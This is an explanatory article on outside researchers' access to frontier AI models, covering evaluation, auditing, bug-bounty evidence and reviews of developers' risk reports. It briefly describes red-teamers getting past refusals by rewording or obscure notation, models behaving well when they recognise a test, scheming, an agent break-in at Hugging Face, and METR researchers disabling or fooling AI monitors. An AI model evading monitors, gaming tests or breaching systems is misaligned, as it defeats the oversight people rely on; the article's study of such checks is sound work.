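# External researcher access to frontier AI models

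## What external researcher access is

External researcher access is any arrangement that lets people who do not work for an AI developer study that developer's models, or information about them. Developers here are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and control who may use them. These companies mostly keep a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, on their own computers, so they decide what outsiders can see. Access can range from seeing the answers any paying customer gets to working in the developer's office and examining a model still in training.

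### The information problem

The case for giving outsiders access to frontier models starts from a shortage of reliable information about them. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes AI governance as partly an information problem. People choosing a chatbot, campaigning for a safety standard or drafting a bill all need to know what a model can do, whether it reliably acts as its users and makers intend, and how it affects the world, but the developer holds most of that knowledge. Anderljung and colleagues call good information "close to a necessary condition" for good decisions, though they don't claim it is sufficient, and they find it hard to imagine how a society could keep aircraft or medicines safe without it.

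Developers publish a good deal of information about their models, and policymakers use it. Relying on it alone is risky because a company may know about a danger and conceal it, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years with data on the harm their products caused. Even an honest developer will still miss important flaws, because a large language model can behave in so many ways and researchers understand its inner workings so poorly. A developer with a product to sell also has some incentive not to look very hard. Outsiders can check a developer's claims if they have the evidence behind them, but to find flaws nobody has noticed, they need access to the model itself and the freedom to test it in unusual ways. External scrutiny is the general name for all examination of a model by outsiders, including both kinds of work.

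### Who checks a frontier model

Developers do most of the testing and bear the main responsibility for safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, describes the usual process. Internal teams first test whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons. If it has, they add safeguards, test those, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In this account, outside assessments add to the internal work but do not replace it.

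An auditor checks a system or a company against a stated standard or claim and gives a verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the job more demandingly, as rigorously evaluating a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards and verifying its safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. This definition is more a proposal for how the profession should work than a description of current practice.

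Regulators write binding rules and can punish companies that break them, but they have asked for little outside testing so far. According to WAMC's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), no law required third-party evaluation as of the end of September 2026, and the European Union's AI Act only recommended it.

Britain and the United States also run government institutes that test models without regulating them: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both originally called "AI Safety Institutes". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency and tests models before and after release under voluntary agreements with developers. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes the two institutes' November 2024 evaluation of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which measured its skill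 in biology, software and hacking. The model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of those at apprentice level. The institutes also found that determined users could get answers that its safeguards should have blocked. Newer models have made those scores obsolete, but the cooperation continued.

Outside researchers (academics, nonprofits and specialist firms) have none of a regulator's powers and much less inside knowledge than the developer's staff. They contribute methods that the developer did not choose and expertise that it may not have in-house. The Frontier Model Forum gives METR and Apollo Research as examples. METR, a nonprofit, has its own task suites for measuring whether a model can do AI research unaided. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions.

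### First, second and third parties

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, places evaluators on a spectrum of independence from the developer. First-party evaluators are the developer's own staff, second-party evaluators are outsiders under contract to the developer, and third-party evaluators are independent of it.

Developers use the term "third-party" more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum applies it to experts whom a company brings in to design tests for its internal use. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) applies it to suppliers who sign confidentiality agreements and may take payment. A company that reports "third-party testing" may therefore mean what Longpre and colleagues would call second-party work. A third-party evaluator is an organisation, separate from both developer and customer,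 that either tests models or reviews a developer's safety claims. Its independence can vary from job to job, depending on the terms it signs.

### Red-teaming, evaluation, audit and open-ended research

Suppose the worry is that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. External researchers could investigate this in several ways, and they would learn quite different things from each.

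Red-teamers try to make the system fail so that the developer can fix it. They would try to get past the model's refusals by rewording the request, persisting over a long conversation, or replacing a chemical's usual name with an obscure notation. They produce a list of weaknesses in the safeguards.

Evaluators give the model questions or tasks and score the results, as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio does with its Virology Capabilities Test. Some evaluations rely on judgement instead of an answer key. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request, however harmful, and to rate how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming because the experts were judging how useful the model's help was, not attacking a particular safeguard.

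An auditor would check whether the evidence supports the developer's statement that the model gives amateurs no meaningful help, and whether the company followed its own procedures. OpenAI has commissioned something close to this. It trained its open-weight gpt-oss models (whose weights anyone can download) to be as dangerous as it could make them, then had outsiders review the method and results, because few organisations beyond the big developers could have rerun the experiment. OpenAI adopted some of the reviewers' recommendations and explained why it rejected others. This was a methodology review rather than an audit, because there was no outside standard and the reviewers gave no verdict.

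Open-ended research has no fixed list of questions. A researcher might begin with questions about viruses and end up studying why the model behaves differently when it appears to recognise a test. Anderljung and colleagues have this kind of work in mind when they suggest thinking of outside scrutinisers as "scientists rather than auditors", who advance understanding as well as comparing a system with best practice.

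The labels matter most when testers find no problems. A red team that fails to break a safeguard has shown only that those people could not break it in the time they had. A low score on an evaluation may be a false negative, meaning that the test missed a real danger. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told WAMC that it is hard to draw conclusions from results beyond the specific settings of the test. Even a passed audit is only as good as the standard it used. METR saw the risk of confusion early. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as piloting "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures", which provide much less assurance than the word "audit" suggests.

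### Hard cases

A biologist whom OpenAI pays to test an unreleased model has external researcher access even if she may not publish without permission, because she studies the model and is not on the staff. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require such testers to get written approval before publishing, and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy and never makes payment depend on the result. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published reports after such a review. Anthropic's arrangement with SecureBio in October 2026 also required approval before publication, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. This second-party work is useful for finding things the developer missed, but much less useful as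 a check on the developer's claims. The excerpts do not show OpenAI suppressing an unwelcome report, but the public would have no way to tell if it did.

Whether a rival developer counts as external depends on the definition. Anderljung and colleagues define external actors as those "not employed by an AI developer", which, read strictly, excludes a competitor's staff. This exclusion is probably unintended, because they also list private companies among the possible scrutinisers. The sensible test is whether the tester works for the company that made the model. By that test, OpenAI and Anthropic were both outsiders when they examined each other's models in 2025, and both had skills and computing power that few nonprofits can match. But a competitor gains by embarrassing its rival, and two competitors that test each other may both gain by being lenient. These interests are a reason to give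 their findings less weight, though the findings still deserve attention.

Government institutes count as external under any of these definitions. Under a voluntary agreement, they get only the access the developer consents to, even though they can look like regulators. They also serve governments that have their own aims. The director of the American institute, for example, presented the 2024 test as part of a mission to "fuel continued American innovation while preventing malicious use". But these institutes could be hard to replace, because some of the knowledge needed to judge a biological weapons risk may exist only inside a few governments.

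A user who stumbles on a flaw has a customer account but no research arrangement. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not have hurt anybody. An incident occurs when real harm, loss or a policy violation follows. Users have found a great deal by accident, and Anderljung and colleagues note that many capabilities of past models came to light only after release. An accidental discovery is not yet research, but it becomes external scrutiny when the user reports the flaw with enough detail for somebody else to check it.

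### The ASPIRE framework

Letting an outsider look does not guarantee that the outsider sees anything. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, had external auditors, and they failed to uncover and report its fraud. They depended on its management and worked to formulaic standards, and the committee that oversaw them lacked expertise and resources. Anderljung and colleagues drew up six requirements with failures like this in view, and named them ASPIRE after their initials:

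- Access: scrutinisers need the model and information about its development and use, and often versions without safeguards, earlier versions or the model's internals.
- Searching attitude: they must hunt for unknown dangers as well as run fixed tests, which a company can game, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.
- Proportionality: a model that is more capable, more novel or more widely used should face closer scrutiny, as a new aircraft design does compared with an altered one.
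- Independence: the developer must give up some control over who does the work and for what pay, what they study and how, what access they get, and who hears the results.
- Resources: the work takes time, money and computing power, and rushing it leads to poor assessments.
- Expertise: no single team knows enough about everything a general-purpose model can do, so scrutiny has to draw on many disciplines.

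The support for this list comes mainly from other industries, not from trials with AI models, and the paper does not specify how much of each item is enough. The list is still a good checklist, partly because one missing item can undermine the rest. For example, whoever controls access has what Anderljung and colleagues call a "de-facto veto power" over the scrutiny, however expert or well paid the scrutinisers are.

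In October 2026, Anthropic published its own list of what evaluators need, which partly overlaps with ASPIRE. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) summarises the four conditions as expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. ASPIRE treats publication as part of independence, and it includes resources, which Anthropic's list does not. Evaluators are particularly short of time. WAMC reports that SecureBio got four business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026, well below the minimum of twenty that an independent evaluation often needs according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. Anderljung and colleagues wanted at least six months of outside scrutiny before release for the frontier models of 2023, though that figure covers the whole testing period and is not strictly comparable with one evaluator's slot.

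Anderljung and colleagues expect even good scrutiny to miss some important risks, and they worry that people will trust its results too much. They also point out that findings have an effect only if they change somebody's decision.

### From GPT-4 to embedded evaluators

External researcher access is only a few years old. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, test early versions. The testers cautioned that to judge the model reliably they would need the final version and a chance to train it further themselves. That same year, fifteen companies signed White House commitments that called for external red-teaming, and Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI. By 2025, OpenAI was giving outside assessors early snapshots of its o3 model as well as release candidates, according to its answers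 in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for its own pilot. Safety researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the pilot much narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

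## Why outsiders can find what developers, auditors and regulators miss

Two independent arguments support the claim that outside researchers will find dangers that everyone else misses. The first is that outsiders are rewarded for finding different things, so even one with exactly the developer's training would have less reason to keep quiet. The second is that outsiders may notice what a developer can't see, since even a perfectly honest developer would have blind spots.

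### The argument from incentives

1. A developer that finds a danger in its own model may have to delay a release, pay for a repair or lose customers, so it has some reason not to look, or not to tell.
2. Auditors check a company against a standard, and they have little reason to pursue a danger that the standard leaves out.
3. Regulators learn most of what they know about a product from the company that makes it.
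4. Researchers gain money, reputation or both when they discover something new, including things the developer would rather not hear.
5. People are more likely to find and report what they gain by finding.
6. So researchers with enough access will report some dangers that developers, auditors and regulators leave undiscovered or undisclosed.

A company's safety team can test its own model in good faith and still choose tests that the model is likely to pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes pressure on these teams to narrow the scope of their tests, or to sign off early, so that a product can launch on time. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, complained in a keynote that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

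Regulators depend on developers for information partly because they lack the staff to find it themselves. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, and to adapt as model designs change. Regulators can demand documents, but they need to know which ones to ask for.

### Four failures of oversight

People who make the incentive argument often point to scandals in other industries. Four of these illustrate different premises of the argument, though none matches AI exactly.

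The tobacco companies are the clearest case of an industry concealing what it knew. Besides hiding their data, they made fraudulent claims about safety, as Anderljung and colleagues note. But they knew what they were concealing, whereas an AI developer often doesn't know what its model can do. Outsiders also needed nothing from the companies to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, because they could compare smokers with non-smokers. Researchers could study some effects of chatbots in the same way, but not a danger that has yet to hurt anyone, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

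The Enron case is better evidence about auditors' conflicts of interest than about what auditors miss when standards have gaps. Enron's auditors did work to formulaic standards, but accounting had long-established rules, and Enron's executives were breaking them. An auditor more independent of management could have caught much of the fraud using those rules. An auditor of a frontier model, however, may be fully independent and still have no agreed standard to apply.

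Volkswagen designed diesel cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them. Outside researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment and measured far higher emissions. They found the flaw because they used a method that the official testers did not. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the test, but a language model can learn to behave differently under test without anybody intending it. In that case the developer knows no more about the problem than the regulator does, and has good reason to welcome outside researchers.

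Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Anderljung and colleagues blame the crashes partly on a certification process rushed by Boeing's competition over delivery dates. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with American prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about the flight-control software involved. The regulator had depended on what the company told it. But academics might not have done better, since they would have needed Boeing's documents or a simulator to discover the fault. Aviation has well-tested engineering methods, a regulator that can ground aircraft, and investigators who recover flight recorders after a crash. AI oversight has nothing as mature, so AI regulators may depend on developers even more than the aviation regulator depended on Boeing.

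### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Four famous scandals are a biased sample, because nobody writes about the frauds that auditors prevented. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined every reported fraud in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, were not the main detectors. Their earlier working paper credited the SEC with revealing 6% of frauds, auditors and the media with 14% each, industry regulators with 16% and employees with 19%.

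These figures support the idea that people with different motives catch more fraud between them than the official watchdogs do. But the largest single group, employees, were insiders, and Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern partly by who had access to information. An outsider who wants to find fraud can do little without seeing the accounts.

Reputation was also a weak motive. Dyck and colleagues saw little sign that people in general gained much in reputation by exposing fraud, except for journalists working on large cases. Money worked better. Rewards for exposing frauds against the government affected detection without producing more frivolous lawsuits. The finding on reputation casts some doubt on the premise that researchers gain by discovery, since academics are rewarded largely through reputation. It suggests that access alone may not be enough to get people looking.

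Some evidence also suggests that official overseers can improve. Before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 in response to the scandals, people with an explicit duty to look for fraud found 35% of the cases. Afterwards, they found slightly more than half. A government worried about what AI auditors miss could therefore strengthen the auditors as well as invite in researchers. All of these percentages cover only frauds that somebody eventually revealed, so the number that stayed hidden is unknown.

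### The argument from diversity

1. A frontier model can respond to so many inputs in so many ways that no team can test more than a tiny fraction of them.
2. People decide where to look according to their training, tools and assumptions.
3. People who share these tend to look in the same places and overlook the same flaws.
4. Adding more such people therefore brings diminishing returns, and some flaws stay hidden however many of them search.
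5. Some outsiders have different training, tools and assumptions.
6. So adding those outsiders exposes flaws that a larger internal team would miss.

This argument depends heavily on the claim that more of the same testing isn't enough, and there is a mathematical case for that claim when the harm is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a test that finds no harm should change testers' estimate of the risk. Suppose a model produces some harmful output either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, and the testers think both rates equally likely. If they run 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench test set, and see no harm, the probability that they have the worse model falls from 50% to only about 44% by Kaur's formula.

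The same clean result would be strong evidence about a common harm. If a model produced the harm either once in 100 prompts or once in 200, the probability of the higher rate would fall from 50% to about 7%. For harms rarer than about one in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds of the higher rate. These results assume that the trials are roughly independent. Kaur, who works in a security vendor's research laboratory, does not claim to know which real dangers are that rare.

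Kaur's proposed remedy is a more discriminating test, one that usually succeeds against a dangerous model and usually fails against a safe one. If a campaign of attacks would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts aimed at a harm that occurs once in 1,000. The percentages are hypothetical, but a tester with a new method for exposing a particular danger may be more useful than thousands of extra prompts. The same calculation applies to a tester inside the company.

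The evidence that testers share blind spots is thinner. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that most AI experts fail to consider threats from insiders, and that most testing still uses only English. If a model's safeguards fail only in Bengali, a company could double its team of English-speaking testers and still not notice. *Frontier AI Auditing* also points to the tendency of people in close-knit teams to keep their doubts to themselves and find collective reasons to dismiss warnings.

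Developers know about this problem. At the workshop Stanford HAI reported on, Victoria Westerhoff, who leads Microsoft's AI red team, said that diverse testing needs diverse teams, so hers works with people across Microsoft and with external experts on specific harms. This is a reasonable response, but a company that wants Bengali speakers or virologists can hire them, so the need for diversity doesn't by itself show that some testers should work outside the company. That case also depends on incentives, because employees rely on the company for their pay and promotion.

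Outsiders can study several companies' models, which gives them information a developer can't easily get. Longpre and Appel explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one system is often present in similar systems, so a researcher who finds one can also test competitors' models for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly predicts that auditors who work with several developers will notice patterns that no single developer could see.

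### A worked example of a shared blind spot

Simple arithmetic shows how much a blind spot could matter. The numbers are illustrative and were not measured at any AI company.

Suppose ten insiders search a model for flaws, and their methods cannot detect 30% of the flaws. Each insider has a 20% chance of finding any one of the others, independently of colleagues. The chance that all ten miss a detectable flaw is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so they find about 89% of the detectable flaws, which is about 62% of the total.

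Now the company can add either ten more insiders or five outsiders. The outsiders are no more skilled than the staff, with the same 0.2 chance of finding each flaw, but they may not share the staff's blind spot.

| Who searches | Share of all flaws found |
|---|---|
| Ten insiders | 62% |
| Twenty insiders | 69% |
| Ten insiders and five outsiders with no blind spot | 88% |
| Ten insiders and five outsiders with half the insiders' blind spot | 78% |
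| Ten insiders and five outsiders with the same blind spot | 68% |

Twenty insiders already find close to 70% of the flaws, which is the most that any number of insiders could find. Adding five outsiders helps much more than adding five insiders because the outsiders find about two-thirds of the flaws that insiders can't see. If the outsiders shared the insiders' whole blind spot, they would add only as much as five more insiders.

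The result also depends on whether the insiders have a blind spot. Without one, ten insiders would find 89% of flaws, ten insiders and five outsiders would find 96%, and twenty insiders would find 99%, so the company would do better to hire ten more insiders. But with these numbers, adding five outsiders finds more flaws than adding ten insiders once the blind spot covers about 4% of flaws. The example treats all flaws as equally serious, although the hidden 4% could be trivial or could include the worst flaw.

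Testers may sometimes miss a problem for reasons that have little to do with their backgrounds. Kaur considers a model that detects when it is being tested and then follows a single strategy of behaving well. Every team whose tests the model recognises sees the same good behaviour, so pooling results from many teams adds much less information than it appears to. Outsiders would help only if they could test the model in a way it did not recognise, or find some other kind of evidence.

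### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Nobody knows how many flaws a real model has, so nobody can say what percentage a team has found. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake, offers a rough estimate. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the marked fish turn up in a second catch. If a quarter of them do, the second catch probably contains about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

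The method used to estimate fish populations can also estimate how many flaws a model has. Suppose insiders find 40 flaws and outsiders, searching separately, find 25, with 10 flaws on both lists. The outsiders have found 10 of the insiders' 40 flaws, or 25%. If they found flaws in general at the same rate, their 25 flaws are a quarter of the total, which must be about 100 (40 × 25 ÷ 10). The two groups have found 55 different flaws between them (40 + 25 − 10), so about 45 remain unfound.

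The estimate assumes that an insider finding a flaw does not change the chance that an outsider will find it too. If the groups agree to search different areas, few flaws will appear on both lists and the estimate will be too high. If some flaws are easy for everyone to find, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

A shared blind spot causes the second kind of error, which can be badly misleading. Suppose the ten insiders and five outsiders search a model with 100 flaws, 30 of which neither group can see. On average, the insiders would find about 62 and the outsiders about 47, with 42 on both lists. The formula would give a total of about 70. Because the two groups together had found about 67, the company would believe it had found nearly everything, when a third of the flaws were still undiscovered. A large overlap is reassuring only if the two groups search differently.

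Deciding what to count is also difficult. At a hacking event in 2024, 495 participants wrote 200 reports of flaws in an openly available language model. *To Err is AI* (2024), an account of the event, describes how important it became to separate systematic flaws from individual failures. Two people who each provoke a bad answer may have found two flaws or the same one twice, and the estimate depends on which.

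### Evidence from software bug bounties

The best data on what extra searchers contribute comes from bug bounties, in which a company rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws in its software. Web browsers are especially useful to study because their makers keep public records of who reported each flaw.

Outsiders find a substantial share of browser flaws. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found that, over about three years, bounty hunters supplied 28% of the repaired flaws listed in Google's security advisories for Chrome and 24% of those in Mozilla's for Firefox. Each programme cost less than $600,000 for the whole period, which compared well with employing full-time security researchers. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger set of records.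 It counted 12,221 reports from outsiders and 13,137 from insiders for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. For Firefox, it counted 1,837 from outsiders and 4,229 from insiders.

The diversity argument depends on outsiders finding different flaws from insiders, which Atefi and colleagues tested in Chromium and Firefox. In both browsers, internal and external reports differed significantly in severity, type of weakness, affected component and programming language. In Chromium, insiders most often reported errors in which a program accesses memory outside the space set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported errors in which a program uses memory after giving it up. In Firefox, the most common type of weakness was the same for both groups, though the overall distributions still differed.

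Outsiders and staff may find different flaws partly because they tend to examine different versions of the software and because staff use automated tools. In Chromium, 78.9% of external reports concerned the stable release that the public uses, compared with 50.1% of internal ones. The difference in findings therefore doesn't prove that outsiders think differently, but the company still learned from them about flaws that its own staff reported less often.

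Two people seldom report the same browser flaw. Depending on the browser and the kind of release, between about 4% and 12% of flaws had a second, independent finder. These shares would be higher if companies didn't often repair flaws within days, which leaves less time for someone else to find them. Rediscoveries cluster soon after the first report, and Atefi and colleagues infer that a limited pool of flaws is quick and easy to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time. The chance of rediscovery varied a lot by type of flaw, so a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of browser flaws would probably be too low if it treated them all as equally easy to find.

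Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, compared 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for other organisations. The number of flaws found rose with the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers finds slightly more than twice as many flaws. Each researcher found only a limited number in any one programme before the search became much harder. Maillart and colleagues conclude that researchers complement each other and can't simply be substituted for one another. They recommend prioritising recruiting new people over retaining those who have already done well.

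The exponent probably overstates the benefit of large crowds. If researchers search a fixed pool of flaws, returns must eventually diminish, as they do in the worked example. The exponent also comes from comparing different companies' programmes, and a company with a large, faulty product is likely to have more flaws to find and to attract more researchers. The finding that individuals run out of discoveries is more persuasive because it follows from the diversity argument, but it would also follow if researchers got bored or found better-paid work elsewhere.

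In *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors*, Zhao, Grossklags and Chen (2014) analysed 16,446 reports by 3,254 contributors to Wooyun, formerly China's main platform for reporting flaws in websites. They concluded that more participation, and the diversity that came with it, made discovery more productive. The trade publication GCN (2015) reported that the leading contributors had supplied only a fraction of the reports and that less active contributors also sent in good work.

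Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* found that the top 100 hackers on HackerOne had made 40,690 of almost 72,000 submissions, and that the top five alone accounted for nearly a tenth. A large crowd may therefore be useful partly because it is more likely to include a few exceptional people. This is a problem for a developer choosing whom to admit, since it would have to recognise those people in advance.

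The same data can test the incentive argument's assumption that rewards produce discoveries. Walshe and Simpson found that a programme's average bounty explained only about 5% of the variation in how many reports it received. IMDEA Software (2016), a Spanish research institute, summarised another analysis of HackerOne that found a significant positive relationship between money and reports. These findings may not conflict, because a statistically significant relationship can still be weak. Almost one in ten of the reports Walshe and Simpson examined earned nothing, and they say many hackers work for reputation, which gets them invited to private programmes. Reputation does seem to motivate people here, perhaps because the platform's published rankings make it unusually valuable.

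All of this concerns conventional software, where a flaw usually has a definite location and a repair removes it. Chowdhury warned at the Stanford workshop that AI systems are harder to evaluate, because they behave probabilistically and it is hard to identify how a harm comes about. An AI flaw may appear in one answer out of fifty and resist repair. These differences make it risky to apply the percentages to AI. The case for having varied searchers is not obviously weaker for AI, and it may be stronger, since a language model accepts a much wider range of inputs than a browser.

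### What developers stand to lose, and what they know

Developers have good reasons to find flaws in their own products. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several ways rigorous outside checks benefit developers, including catching problems before they become costly incidents and winning the trust of business customers. On this view, developers are less tempted to ignore flaws than the incentive argument implies.

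The argument that developers are tempted to overlook flaws in their own models exaggerates the temptation for some flaws. If a coding model deletes customers' files, the customers will complain and leave, so the developer has every reason to find the fault early. The temptation is greater when the harm would fall on people who aren't customers, take years to appear, or be hard to trace to one company's model. Help with biological weapons could meet all three conditions. A developer must also weigh an uncertain future loss against the definite loss from missing a launch date, and the people making that decision may have left before the future loss occurs. The argument is therefore strongest for rare, severe harms to the public and fairly weak for everyday faults.

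Outsiders can be useful even though developers know their systems better and have the training data, the earlier versions and the engineers who built them. In the worked example, suppose each outsider has only a 0.04 chance of finding any given flaw, a fifth of an insider's chance. Adding five outsiders would still raise the total found to 69%, as much as adding ten insiders would, because outsiders can find some of the 30% of flaws that insiders cannot. If lack of access pushes outsiders' chances close to zero, this advantage disappears.

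### Researchers chase striking results

Outside researchers are rewarded more for discoveries than for thorough coverage. A researcher who makes a famous chatbot say something outrageous will get more attention than one who spends six months confirming that a safeguard works. The bounty data shows signs of this. Maillart and colleagues found that discoveries fell after a programme's launch, and that each new programme elsewhere on the platform was associated with about one fewer report a month at existing ones. Researchers were leaving for programmes where flaws were still easy to find.

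Researchers can also look for flaws other than those that matter most. Atefi and colleagues compared the flaws that bounty hunters reported with those that criminals had exploited. Every exploited Chromium flaw affected the stable release, and relatively few of outsiders' Firefox reports concerned the component that attackers exploited most. These differences are tentative because the comparison included only 37 exploited flaws for Chromium and 18 for Firefox. Atefi and colleagues suggest adjusting rewards to steer hunters towards the kinds of flaw that attackers use.

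Kaur gives a more technical reason to distrust striking results. Red-teamers like to report how often their attacks succeed, but an attack that works equally well on safe and dangerous models doesn't help tell them apart. A 90% success rate could be important or worthless, depending on how often the attack succeeds against a model known to be safe. But Kaur's calculations also support searching for failures when harms are rare. With 520 prompts and a harm that occurs about once in 10,000, observing a single failure provides more than 25 times as much evidence as observing none. For common harms, observing no failures can be more informative, and developers and auditors are better placed to do this duller testing than people whose careers depend on publishing discoveries.

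### A small community

The most damaging objection to the diversity argument is that the outsiders may not be very different. The same few organisations keep appearing in frontier AI evaluation. METR, for example, takes part in both Anthropic's arrangement for embedded evaluators and OpenAI's pilot. People also move between evaluators and developers, often enough that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes cooling-off periods in both directions. The proposal is meant to protect independence, but staff who move carry assumptions and methods with them as well as loyalties.

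If evaluators have read the same papers as the developer's own team, worry about the same threats and run similar tests in English, they belong in the last row of the table. They would still be useful for checking the developer's claims, because they have less reason to protect its product, but they would find few kinds of flaws that the team had missed. Worse, their agreement with the team could look like independent confirmation.

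A developer or government that wants the benefits of diversity therefore has to select for it. It might admit a virologist who has never worked on AI, or a team that works in Hindi, before a third group of machine-learning specialists. Anderljung and colleagues suggest having several independent teams work on the same model and structuring their pay to reward those that expose flaws. If each team listed the flaws it found before seeing the other teams' lists, the organisers could also see which teams regularly found flaws that the others missed.

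## What outside researchers have found

If outside researchers find flaws that developers miss, there should be examples by now. A published report of a flaw doesn't by itself show that the developer missed it, because the developer may have known about it for months. To tell, it helps to know what the developer knew beforehand and where its staff had already looked.

Outsiders' findings fall into four kinds:

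- New flaw: the developer did not know about it. The best evidence is a dated internal record or an admission by the developer. A quick repair is weaker evidence, because the developer may have been planning it anyway.
- Undisclosed flaw: the developer knew about it but had not told the public.
- Confirmation: the outsiders reach the same conclusion as the developer, which means more if they used different evidence.
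- False alarm: the flaw does not exist, or appears only because of the way the outsiders tested.

Only flaws the company didn't know about show that outsiders found something its staff had missed, and the staff might have found those flaws soon afterward. Reporting flaws the company knew about but hadn't disclosed is also useful, because customers and legislators can't act on information that stays inside a company. Some of the cases below fall into more than one category because a single investigation can produce several kinds of finding.

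### Attacking the monitors

Developers now use AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser) for much of their own engineering, and they run monitoring software to catch agents that misbehave. In early 2026, Anthropic let a METR researcher spend three weeks inside the company trying to defeat some of its monitoring and security systems. The researcher found several vulnerabilities that METR describes as novel. OpenAI later gave a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee three weeks to attack its monitoring system, and METR announced in October that they had also found novel vulnerabilities.

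These are the clearest examples of new flaws among the cases here. METR called the weaknesses "novel", a description a company might prefer because leaving a known weakness unrepaired would look worse. But METR's researchers were working alongside people who could have told them if the weaknesses were already known.

The flaws at Anthropic may be less alarming than they sound. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But a real model plans in a chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works, which monitors can read. METR believes the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. It concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat.

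Neither exercise shows that the researchers succeeded because they were outsiders. Either company could have had one of its own engineers attack the monitors for three weeks, and might have got the same list. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the idea for the Anthropic exercise came from an Anthropic employee. The outsiders certainly contributed three weeks of skilled work that the company had not yet done itself, or had not done as well.

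### Errors in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. A mistake in one of these reports is a flaw in the case for a model's safety, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model is dangerous.

The series began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that the risk of the company's models taking misaligned actions that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts, then asked for further evidence and received it in writing and in conversation. METR (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the report's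 evaluations would not make obvious. METR thought this was unlikely, and the possibility reduced its confidence only slightly. METR had identified a gap in the tests, but nobody had shown that Opus 4 reasoned this way.

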